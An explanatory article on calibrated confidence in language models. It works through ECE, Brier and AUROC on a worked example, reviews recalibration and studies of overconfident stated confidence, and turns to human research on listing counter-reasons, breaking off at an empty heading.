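# Prompting language models for calibrated confidence: counter-reasons, defined scales and short justifications

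## What is a model's confidence score, and what makes one good?

A large language model nearly always answers a factual question, and its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. People use these scores to decide which answers to accept and which to escalate to a human reviewer. The methods for judging the scores are older than language models. Glenn Brier published a rule for grading weather forecasters' probabilities in 1950. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues ran similar tests on image and document classifiers and found that the classifiers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

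The most direct way to get a score is to ask for it. *Stated confidence*, which many papers call verbalized confidence, is the confidence a model writes in its reply, as a number or a phrase. For example, in *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT and GPT-4 to give a guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that it was correct.

One way to compute a confidence score is from *token probabilities*. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and one can combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer into a score, which an ordinary chat user never sees. Another way is to measure *agreement among samples*, which doesn't require access to token probabilities. One asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it generates the reply, and takes the share of replies that give the same answer.

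These signals are not interchangeable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models and found a rank correlation of only 0.086 between raw stated confidence and signals from repeated samples and the models' internal activations. Token probabilities are also not a fixed standard for judging stated confidence, because they depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer the same and changed only that text. They measured how well each score separated right from wrong answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The token score averaged 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence scored 0.702 for the same answers.

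### Calibration and discrimination

A score is *calibrated* if 80 percent of the answers that carry an 80 are right, 60 percent of those that carry a 60, and so on up and down the scale. With $C$ for the score, as a fraction of 1, and $A$ for the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), the condition is

$$P(A = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. Brom and Weigang (2026) point out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that it implies nothing about any single answer, and that one wrong answer with a confidence score of 80 is no evidence of bad calibration. Calibration also differs from accuracy. In the proof exercises of *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model but badly calibrated, while Claude Opus 4.5 was much better calibrated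 but right only 41 percent of the time. A model's *overconfidence* is the amount by which its average stated confidence exceeds its share of right answers.

*Discrimination* is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the scores are overall. A model that writes 95 on every right answer and 85 on every wrong one discriminates perfectly, but the 85 is badly misleading because none of those answers are right. Conversely, if a model is right 70 percent of the time and writes 70 on every answer, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone choose which answers to check.

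### The metrics on one hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only three scores.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 30 | 21 | 9 | 0.70 |
| 60 | 20 | 9 | 11 | 0.45 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

Accuracy is 0.70. Mean confidence is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.835, so the model is overconfident by 0.135. Everything that follows needs only a score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was right, both of which are in the table. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that correctness is easy to judge in multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code, but much harder to judge in open-ended writing, where many replies are acceptable.

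**Expected calibration error (ECE)** groups the answers into bands by score, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy within each band, and averages the gaps with weights for the number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$, $N$ the number in all, $\text{acc}_b$ the share right in the band and $\text{conf}_b$ its mean confidence. The top band is 15 points too high, the middle one 10 and the bottom one 15, so

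$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.135.$$

ECE equals the overconfidence in this example only because confidence is too high in every band. If it were too low in one band, ECE would be larger than the overconfidence. ECE can also change with where the bands are drawn, and chance alone raises it when a band contains few answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out a more serious defect: ECE is zero if every answer gets the same score, equal to the model's overall accuracy.

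**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the score $c_i$ and the outcome $a_i$, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - a_i)^2$$

A right answer at 95 has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025, and a wrong one has 0.95² = 0.9025. The 50 answers at 95 add 40 × 0.0025 + 10 × 0.9025 = 9.125. The 30 answers at 80 add 21 × 0.04 + 9 × 0.64 = 6.6, and the 20 at 60 add 9 × 0.16 + 11 × 0.36 = 5.4. The total is 21.125, or about 0.211 per answer over the 100 answers. The ten wrong answers at 95 account for more than two fifths of the total.

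The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that in expectation nothing beats reporting the true probability. It mixes calibration with discrimination, but one can take it apart. Ghosh and colleagues use a decomposition that goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between each band's confidence and its accuracy, here 0.01875. Resolution is the average squared gap between each band's accuracy and overall accuracy, here 0.0175. It grows as the scores better separate right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 and depends only on how often the model is right. In the example, overconfidence worsens the result by slightly more than the separation improves it, so the model would have done slightly better on this measure by writing 70 on every answer.

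**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher score. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^{+} = C^{-})$$

$C^{+}$ is the score of the right answer and $C^{-}$ is the score of the wrong one. There are so few distinct scores that we can count the pairs by hand. *B-CARE* (2026) adds the number of wins ($C^{+} > C^{-}$) to half the number of ties ($C^{+} = C^{-}$) and divides by the total number of pairs, which here is 70 × 30 = 2,100.

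- The 40 right answers at 95 beat the 20 wrong answers in the lower bands (800 wins) and tie with the 10 wrong answers at 95 (400 ties).
- The 21 right answers at 80 beat the 11 wrong answers at 60 (231 wins) and tie with the 9 at 80 (189 ties).
- The 9 right answers at 60 beat nothing and tie with 11 (99 ties).

That makes 1,031 wins and 688 ties, and (1,031 + 344) / 2,100 is about 0.655. Nearly a third of the pairs are ties, the price of using only three scores. The figure is modest but not far-fetched. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), a benchmark covering six families of reasoning models, one method that simply prompts the model for its confidence averaged 0.603. (Psychologists often measure the same ability in people with a statistic named meta-d′.)

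A good AUROC on a mixed set of questions also doesn't establish that the model has assessed its particular answer, because a confidence score can do well by reflecting only how hard each question is. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated such a score in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83 without taking any account of the answer.

### Lowering scores and sorting them

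Subtracting 15 points from every score in the example changes 95, 80 and 60 to 80, 65 and 45, and lowers ECE from 0.135 to 0.015. AUROC stays at 0.655 because the answers are still ranked in the same order. Subtracting 30 points instead makes the scores underconfident and raises ECE to 0.165, which is worse than the original, while AUROC is still 0.655.

A prompt with this effect produces a *uniform shift*, lowering all scores alike. A *differential shift* lowers the scores of wrong answers more than those of right answers. Suppose another prompt gives a score of 60 to six of the ten wrong answers that originally scored 95, and leaves all other scores unchanged. ECE improves only to 0.114, but AUROC rises to 0.785.

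| Scores on the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first stated: 95, 80, 60 | 0.135 | 0.211 | 0.655 |
| 15 points off every score | 0.015 | 0.193 | 0.655 |
| 30 points off every score | 0.165 | 0.220 | 0.655 |
| Six wrong answers moved from 95 to 60 | 0.114 | 0.179 | 0.785 |
| 70 on every answer | 0.000 | 0.210 | 0.500 |
| 95 on every right answer, 85 on every wrong one | 0.290 | 0.219 | 1.000 |

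The prompt that shifts scores uniformly by 15 points has a better ECE than the one that shifts them differentially, but a reviewer would prefer the differential shift. A reviewer who checks every answer below the top score finds the same 20 of the 30 errors with the original scores and with the uniform shift. With the differential shift, the reviewer finds 26 but has to read six more answers.

In real data too, one score can be better calibrated than another but have lower resolution. On 842 questions for which they had every signal, Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among ten samples (0.037 against 0.070). But agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because its scores clustered near the models' overall accuracy of 28 percent. In nine of the ten combinations of model and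 task, the calibrated scores never passed 0.50. The models were small, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems, but a nearly constant score can get a low ECE with any model if it is close to the model's overall accuracy.

*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) has an example of the reverse. Microsoft-Decision-1 returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing a number in its reply. Its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.811, but were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.331.

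### What recalibration can and cannot repair

If the only problem with a model's scores is that they are too high, *recalibration* can easily correct them with a curve fitted to answers already marked right or wrong. The standard curves work on the log-odds of the score $p$, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns log-odds back into a probability.

$$\text{Platt scaling: } \sigma(az + b) \qquad\qquad \text{Temperature scaling: } \sigma(z/T)$$

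Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, while temperature scaling fits one, $T$. Both methods use the values that make the known outcomes most probable, based on marked answers kept separate from those used for testing. A temperature above 1 pulls every score toward 50. With $T = 2$, the scores in the example go from 95, 80 and 60 to about 81, 67 and 55, and ECE falls from 0.135 to 0.037. Guo and colleagues got a larger improvement with temperature scaling on an image classifier, reducing ECE from 16.5 percent to 1.3 percent.

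Temperature scaling cannot move a score across 50, so the bottom band in the example stays above its true accuracy of 45 percent. The constant $b$ in Platt scaling removes that restriction. A stated confidence of 100 is a bigger problem because its log-odds are infinite, so no temperature changes it. Brom and Weigang had the same problem with Jev, a commercial model that rounds its probabilities to two decimals and puts exactly 1.00 on one option about three quarters of the time.

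Changing $T$ cannot improve discrimination. Because $\sigma(z/T)$ increases with $z$, the correction never changes the ranking of the scores, as *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) points out. The same holds for Platt scaling as long as $a$ is positive. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that fits a staircase function, can merge neighbouring scores into ties, and *Beyond ECE* (2026) attributes small changes in the area under the curve to these ties. None of these methods can distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one when both have the same score.

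In the example, the best possible correction replaces scores of 95, 80 and 60 with the accuracies of their bands, 80, 70 and 45. This reduces ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.1925, the lowest any curve can achieve. After the differential shift, replacing the scores with their bands' accuracies gives a Brier score of 0.158.

Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, tested a model whose confidence scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, answered 57.6 percent of 2,000 questions correctly. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.170 and an AUROC of 0.510, close to chance. Platt scaling cut the ECE to 0.021 by compressing every score into the range from 0.56 to 0.61. The corrected scores had a Brier score of 0.244, the same as a constant score of 0.576 would give.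 AUROC fell slightly to 0.481, probably because five separate curves were fitted on different parts of the data.

Hedna and colleagues also asked the same model whether the answer was correct, and compared the probability of the token "True" for that answer with its probability for alternative answers. This gave a better signal, with an AUROC of 0.694. Temperature scaling brought its ECE to 0.029, and the scores still ranged from 0.14 to 0.86.

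Researchers disagree about whether ranking or calibration matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment than scores that match actual accuracy. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead relies on AUROC, which measures ranking, because the scale of self-reported confidence is often off. AUROC is the better first test for comparing prompts when marked answers exist, because a curve fitted to those answers can easily correct the level of the scores but not their order. Without marked answers, or when a person reads the raw score, the prompt also has to get the level right.

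When a prompt asks only for a confidence number, models tend to give one that is too high. Three changes to the prompt aim to get a more useful response. The first is to ask the model for counter-reasons, which are specific reasons why the answer it just gave could be wrong. The second is to define the scale by stating what scores such as 60 and 90 mean. The third is to ask for a justification of one or two sentences, written to help the person who decides the cases the model refers to them.

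## What happens when a model is simply asked how sure it is?

The plain request adds a sentence or two to the question. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked five models of the time to answer questions from eight sets, ranging from school arithmetic to professional law, and to state their confidence, defined as how likely the answer was to be true. Most scores fell between 80 and 100, usually on a multiple of 5. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and average AUROC from 0.513 to 0.627, so even the best of the five was poor at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

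### Other ways of asking, in 2023

Xiong and colleagues also tried several rewritten requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A step-by-step prompt asks the model to reason before it gives the answer and the score. Self-probing opens a new chat session, shows the question with the proposed answer, and asks how likely that answer is to be correct. A multi-step prompt asks for a confidence $C_i$ in each of the $n$ steps of the reasoning and multiplies them:

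$$C = \prod_{i=1}^{n} C_i$$

The multiplication lowers the score whether or not any step is wrong. Five steps at 95 give 77, and ten give 60.

None of these prompts was best in every test. Self-probing improved most consistently on the plain request with GPT-4, while the best results on GPT-3.5 came from requesting several guesses with a probability for each. The gains were mostly in ECE, and AUROC stayed low. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the step-by-step prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy and ECE over the plain request but worsened its AUROC. GPT-4 solved 93.6 percent of the problems with this prompt and gave every answer a confidence of 100. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, the same as its error rate, but its AUROC was 0.5, so the scores were useless for finding the errors. With the plain request, its ECE was much worse (0.31), but its AUROC was 0.81.

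Asking the model the same question several times helped more than changing the prompt. When Xiong and colleagues scored GPT-3.5's answers by agreement among five samples, the average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.564 when they used the confidence the model stated in a single step-by-step reply.

### The models of 2026

Newer models do better, but unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) has results for many of them, and the table below shows six. The last column, which is not from the benchmark, gives the Brier score a model would get by stating its own overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

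| Model | Share right | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

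The top three do far better than the constant. Gemini 2.5 Pro only matches it, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does much worse, with figures close to those of a model that writes 90 for every answer and is right 55 percent of the time. A human tester had the best ECE.

Good calibration on one benchmark doesn't carry over to every task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents from six labs, once with clean evidence and once with the relevant evidence buried, and asked each for its confidence from 0 to 100. With clean evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reported an average confidence of 98.5 across 123 answers, and 83 percent of them were right. With buried evidence, it still gave 118 of its 123 answers a score of 90 or more, and 96 of those were right. Only one of the other five was right, so a score below 90 did signal a likely error, but a reviewer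 who checked only the answers below 90 would have found just 4 of the 26 errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence, so not all of the newest models are as overconfident as GPT-5.6-sol.

Access to evidence may itself raise confidence scores. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), whose current version reports experiments from August 2026, tested four models on 783 factual questions with and without web search. Search made every model more accurate, but ECE rose from between 0.08 and 0.14 to between 0.17 and 0.27. Kale attributes the rise to overconfidence, but the reported figures are inconsistent with this. With search, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 86.8 percent of questions correctly, so it could be overconfident by at most 13 points, yet the paper gives it an ECE of 0.21 and a Brier score of 0.41. A Brier score that high would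 require low confidence in many correct answers, which is underconfidence. It is plausible that search increases overconfidence, but the size of the effect needs another measurement.

The hardest test so far used problems that nobody had solved. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of proving or disproving, and assign each a probability. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87, and its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714. That is respectable, since the selection had already excluded every problem with a probability below 50 percent. But the model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so they don't show how well it would score a finished answer, which it could in principle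 inspect.

Some evidence also suggests that newer models' verdicts fit their stated confidence better. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models as judges of whether a text is faithful to its source. Asking for confidence tended to make verdicts less accurate in an older group of models that includes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In newer flagship models, accuracy held steady or improved, and verdicts agreed more closely with stated confidence. This agreement shows consistency but does not establish calibration, because a verdict can agree with its confidence score and still be wrong.

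### The same answer, attributed to the model or to the user

A model's overconfidence depends partly on whose answer it is scoring. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects and gives four options per question.

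The researchers tested each of the four options in two positions, once in the model's own turn, as if the model had just given that answer, and once in the user's message, next to the question. They then asked for confidence in the answer and measured it in three ways: the probability of the token "True", a percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they spaced evenly from 0 to 1.

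| Measure of confidence | ECE, model's turn | ECE, user's message | Brier, model's turn | Brier, user's message | Extra confidence in model's turn | The same, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.297 | 0.208 | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.547 | 0.352 | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Seven phrases | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.433 | 0.181 | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

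All columns but the last are averages over the six open models. Only one option in four is right, so the ECEs are far higher than in an ordinary test of a model's chosen answers. A constant score of 25 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. Even with the answer in the user's message, the percentages do much worse than that constant. The phrases do slightly better on average, mainly because of the two Qwen3 models, whose Brier scores fell to about 0.06.

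Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences in them should add up to 100 percent, a check that doesn't require knowing which one is right. When the answer was in the model's own turn, they added up to between roughly 198 and 315 percent, depending on the measure. A sum of 315 means that the average option, right or wrong, got a score of 79. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered the range to roughly 135 to 243 percent, so even the lowest total was about a third too high.

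The size of the effect varies widely between models. For percentages, it was 35 points with Qwen3 30B and 1.5 points with Llama 3.1 70B. The effect also appeared outside multiple choice. Percentages were on average 8 to 17 points higher for answers in the model's turn on arithmetic problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without the answer options.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, should have the opposite effect and raise the scores of the user's answers. They suggest that the model takes an answer's presence in its own turn as evidence that the answer is right, because it would not have given the answer without being confident in it. The extra confidence went to right and wrong answers alike, so their results look mostly like a uniform shift. But one group of wrong answers scored close to 0 in the user's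 message and up to 60 in the model's turn, so putting those answers in the user's message does help to separate right from wrong.

Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show. The experimenters placed each of the four options in the model's turn, so the model would not have chosen most of its "own" answers. The request's wording also changed with the answer's position, from "your answer" in one version to "the answer" in the other, so the word "your" may account for part of the difference.

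Still, the result affects how new prompts should be tested. Self-probing, the steadiest of the 2023 prompts on GPT-4, also shows the answer in a new user message. A prompt that asks for counter-reasons in a fresh session gets the same benefit from moving the answer, apart from anything the counter-reasons add. It should therefore be compared with a plain confidence request that also puts the answer in the user's message.

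Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also traced some of the problem to training. Instruction tuning is the further training that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant. In measurements based on the probabilities of the answer tokens, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but raised ECE by 13.1 points. The chat format, which separates the user's turns from the model's, added another 2.7 points to ECE. The calibration of the models' stated percentages also worsened at each step, with ECE rising from 0.393 in the base models to 0.549 after instruction tuning and 0.608 with the chat format.

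### Where in the network the inflation arises

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a network that raise the model's stated confidence. The study used two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then, in a second turn, stated its confidence from 0 to 99.

A written number is hard to trace through a network, so they measured the preference behind it. Before a model writes a token, every candidate has a raw score called a logit. Zhao and colleagues took the average logit of a set $H$ of high numbers, from 70 to 99, and subtracted the average for a set $L$ of low ones, from 0 to 30:

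$$D = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} \text{logit}(c) - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c \in L} \text{logit}(c)$$

Then they took questions the model had answered wrongly and replaced the wrong answer in the model's turn with the right one, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. In some cases this made $D$ fall sharply, because the model was much less confident in the right answer than it had been in the wrong one. They kept those cases and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the fall.

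The contributions came mostly from the middle and late layers. In Qwen they came almost entirely from the feed-forward blocks in the last third of the network, and in Llama from a few such blocks and two attention heads. The components were much the same for all three sets of questions. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6 percent of the total, removed 74 to 79 percent of the preference for high numbers.

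In a control experiment on Qwen, these components responded to whether the answer was the one the model had produced, and hardly at all to whether it was true. Replacing the model's answer with the right one lowered $D$ by 8.50 on average, compared with 7.71 for a plausible wrong answer and 8.68 for an unrelated phrase of similar length. For a question about a man's occupation that the model had answered with "architect", the unrelated phrase was "board game". This finding applies to the selected cases, where the right answer lowered confidence. In cases where it raised confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different.

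Zhao and colleagues then reduced the inflation by subtracting its typical direction from the ten main components while the model gave its score. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure facts, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The improvements on MMLU were smaller.

The Llama result is weaker than its ECE of 0.020 suggests. Going from a medium strength to a slightly higher one lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Calibration improved and the share of right answers did not change, so the confidence scores must have become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling, which needs no access to the network, reduced ECE to 0.008 on the same questions.

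Zhao and colleagues repeated the search on Qwen2.5-7B and again found feed-forward blocks in the middle and late layers. In total, the experiments cover three small models from two families, all answering short factual questions. They support the claim that in such models a small set of components raises confidence whether or not the answer is correct. They don't show that a model like GPT-5.6-sol has the same components, or that a prompt could act on them. The difference that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured in GPT-5.2 shows that at least one much more capable model is also biased toward its own answers, but it doesn't show where in the model the bias arises.

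### How much the wording of the request matters

If the score depended heavily on the exact wording, comparing prompts would mean little. Two studies measured how much the wording matters, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Xia and colleagues reworded the request for confidence in seven ways. Three versions changed the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100 percent, 0 to 10), others asked for "confidence" or "certainty" instead of "probability", and two offered a list of phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". An answer's scores typically varied by about 9 points out of 100 across these versions (a robustness of 0.913, where robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of an answer's scores). When they reworded only the instruction to answer the question, the scores varied by less than 2 points (a robustness of 0.986).

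Part of the 9-point difference comes from converting phrases into numbers. "Almost certain" counts as 0.95, so a model that writes 100 percent in the numeric version can reach only 95 percent in the phrase version. Scores stayed closer together when only the scale or the key word changed. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less stable than larger ones, especially when the phrases came as a lettered list.

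Kale compared two much more similar requests on 100 questions. One asked the model to rate its confidence between 0 and 1, and the other asked it to include a confidence score between 0 and 1 with its answer. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, or 0.84 and 0.86 with web search. Kale takes this as a sign of stability, but a uniform shift in the scores would not change the correlation, just as it would not change AUROC. A correlation of 0.85 also leaves more than a quarter of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other, which is a lot for two requests that mean the same thing.

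The two findings are compatible because a reworded request mostly keeps the order of the scores but can shift them by several points, and by more if the format changes as well. Anyone who changes the wording therefore has to set a threshold such as "escalate everything below 80" again.

Wording also affected the results of the circuit experiments. When Zhao and colleagues asked "How certain are you that it is correct?", replacing the answer lowered $D$ by 10.63. When they asked how likely the answer was to be accurate, the same replacement lowered it by 3.35. A larger drop is not necessarily better, since these components respond to plausible wrong answers almost as much as to right ones.

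Xia and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence changes little between different answers to the same question, a weakness that rewording the request may not fix. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and measured how much the score changed between the largest group and the smallest, beyond the variation within the largest group. Across four sets of questions, stated confidence changed by only 3 to 8 points, while the probability of the token "True" changed by 18 to 28. That probability changed more when one answer was right and the other wrong (35 points) than when both were right or both wrong (23 points). Stated confidence changed by about the same amount in either case (8.9 and 8.4 points). Its AUROC was correspondingly lower, at 0.60 to 0.66, compared with 0.70 to 0.80 for the probability of "True".

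That experiment tested mostly older open models. GPT-4o, the only commercial one, did somewhat better, with a change of 11 points. But for these models, the plain score depends mainly on the question, and substituting an answer with a different meaning changes the score about as much as rephrasing the request does.

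## Why would listing reasons against an answer correct overconfidence in people?

Asking for counter-reasons comes from research on people. In a typical experiment of the 1970s, volunteers answered general-knowledge questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) summarized the results. Typically, only about 75 percent of the answers given a 90 percent probability were right. When people were certain, they were wrong about 20 percent of the time, even though they trusted those answers enough to bet money on them.

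People might be overconfident because they judge the evidence badly, or because they judge it well and then put too high a number on the result. The second fault would be easier to correct. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained people over 11 sessions of 200 questions, giving feedback on their calibration after each one, and almost all the improvement came after the first session. The trainees had probably just learned to adjust their numbers, much as recalibration adjusts a model's scores. But the improvement didn't carry over to tasks with different content, so poor choice of numbers could not be the whole problem. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people who lean toward an answer look mainly for reasons to support it and disregard the reasons against it.

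### Two experiments with trivia questions

In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For one set of questions, they chose an answer and gave a probability from 50 to 100 percent that it was correct. Before doing the same for the next ten, they filled in a table with every reason they could find for and against each option, and rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7.

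Calibration was clearly better with the table, and the overconfidence that remained was mostly in answers with a probability of 90 percent or more. People also got more answers right, 69.7 percent with reasons compared with 62.9 percent without, according to *Known Unknowns* by Walters, Fernbach and colleagues. That gain would reduce overconfidence by almost 7 percentage points even if nobody lowered their probabilities.

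Filling in the table also took time and effort, which alone might have helped. To find out what mattered, Koriat and colleagues had 200 new volunteers choose an answer, write one or two reasons, and then give a probability. One group wrote the best reason for their answer, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. For comparison, everyone also answered 30 questions without giving reasons.

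Writing a supporting reason changed nothing, presumably because people think of one anyway. This also counts against the idea that extra effort is enough. Writing a contradicting reason improved calibration significantly, though less than the full table had. It was also harder to do. Koriat and colleagues had to leave out 11 of the 66 people in that group because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons, and some of the others slipped occasionally. (The improvement was still significant with the 11 included.)

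The group that wrote one reason of each kind improved only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. This surprised Koriat and colleagues, who expected a benefit because supporting reasons did no harm and contradicting reasons helped. When they read the reasons, they found that the contradicting ones in this group were seldom independent of the supporting ones and often just qualified them or cast doubt on them. For example, someone who chose ancient Rome because "Sabine" sounds Latin might add that names can be misleading, which is a much weaker reason against Rome than a fact that points to India.

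The order of the steps was another possible cause, since people in the first experiment had listed their reasons before choosing. Koriat and colleagues therefore had 44 more people write one reason for each option before choosing. Calibration still did not improve, although some people may have silently decided before writing anything. Koriat and colleagues said they did not fully understand the failure, but suggested that asking for even one supporting reason may be enough to establish the bias, unless people also have to search for all the contradicting ones.

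### Why contradicting reasons didn't predict confidence

The table shows how the reasons in Koriat and colleagues' first experiment correlated with confidence, based on 620 answers from 62 people.

| Type of reason | Number of reasons | Strength of the first reason | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the chosen answer | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Against the rejected answer | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
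| For the rejected answer | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Against the chosen answer | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

The last two rows show the contradicting reasons, which have almost no relation to confidence, even though having to write such a reason improved calibration in the second experiment. Koriat and colleagues explain that the two results compare different things. Having to find contradicting reasons may make people less confident in general, which shows up when comparing answers given with and without the task. Within the task, people still rely on the supporting evidence to decide which of their answers deserve more confidence.

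For prompts, it matters whether listing contradicting reasons lowers confidence in all answers equally or more in answers that are likely to be wrong. If people had used the reasons to tell these answers apart, they should have given lower probabilities when the contradicting reasons were strong, but they didn't. The human result is therefore evidence that the method lowers confidence, but much weaker evidence that it does so more for answers that are likely to be wrong.

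However, the correlations may understate how much people used the contradicting evidence, because it may have affected which answer they chose more than how confident they were. People chose after filling in the table, so a very strong reason against one option would often have led them to choose the other, leaving mostly weak reasons against the chosen answer. Consistent with this, the number of reasons against each option helped predict which one people chose, with a correlation of 0.42.

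### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) applied similar reasoning to social judgments in *Considering the opposite*. They argued that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In two experiments, they tested 150 people for two such biases, the tendency to read new evidence on a social issue as support for one's own view and the tendency to test an impression of someone's personality in a one-sided way. Considering the opposite reduced bias, but the experiments concerned how people handle evidence, so they don't establish that it makes stated probabilities better calibrated.

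Listing reasons against an answer also reduces anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their own estimate toward it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it. They argue that seeing a number brings to mind knowledge consistent with it, and that listing arguments against it makes inconsistent knowledge easier to recall.

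A general warning seems to help much less than listing reasons against an answer. Koriat and colleagues cite earlier work on hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that it was predictable. Telling people to work harder or warning them about the bias didn't reduce it, but having them explain how the opposite outcome could have happened reduced it greatly.

The pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularized, is a similar exercise for plans. Before a project starts, team members imagine that it has already failed and write down why. Because everyone is imagining failure, a member can name a weakness without seeming to oppose the plan.

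### Failures with lawyers and in later experiments

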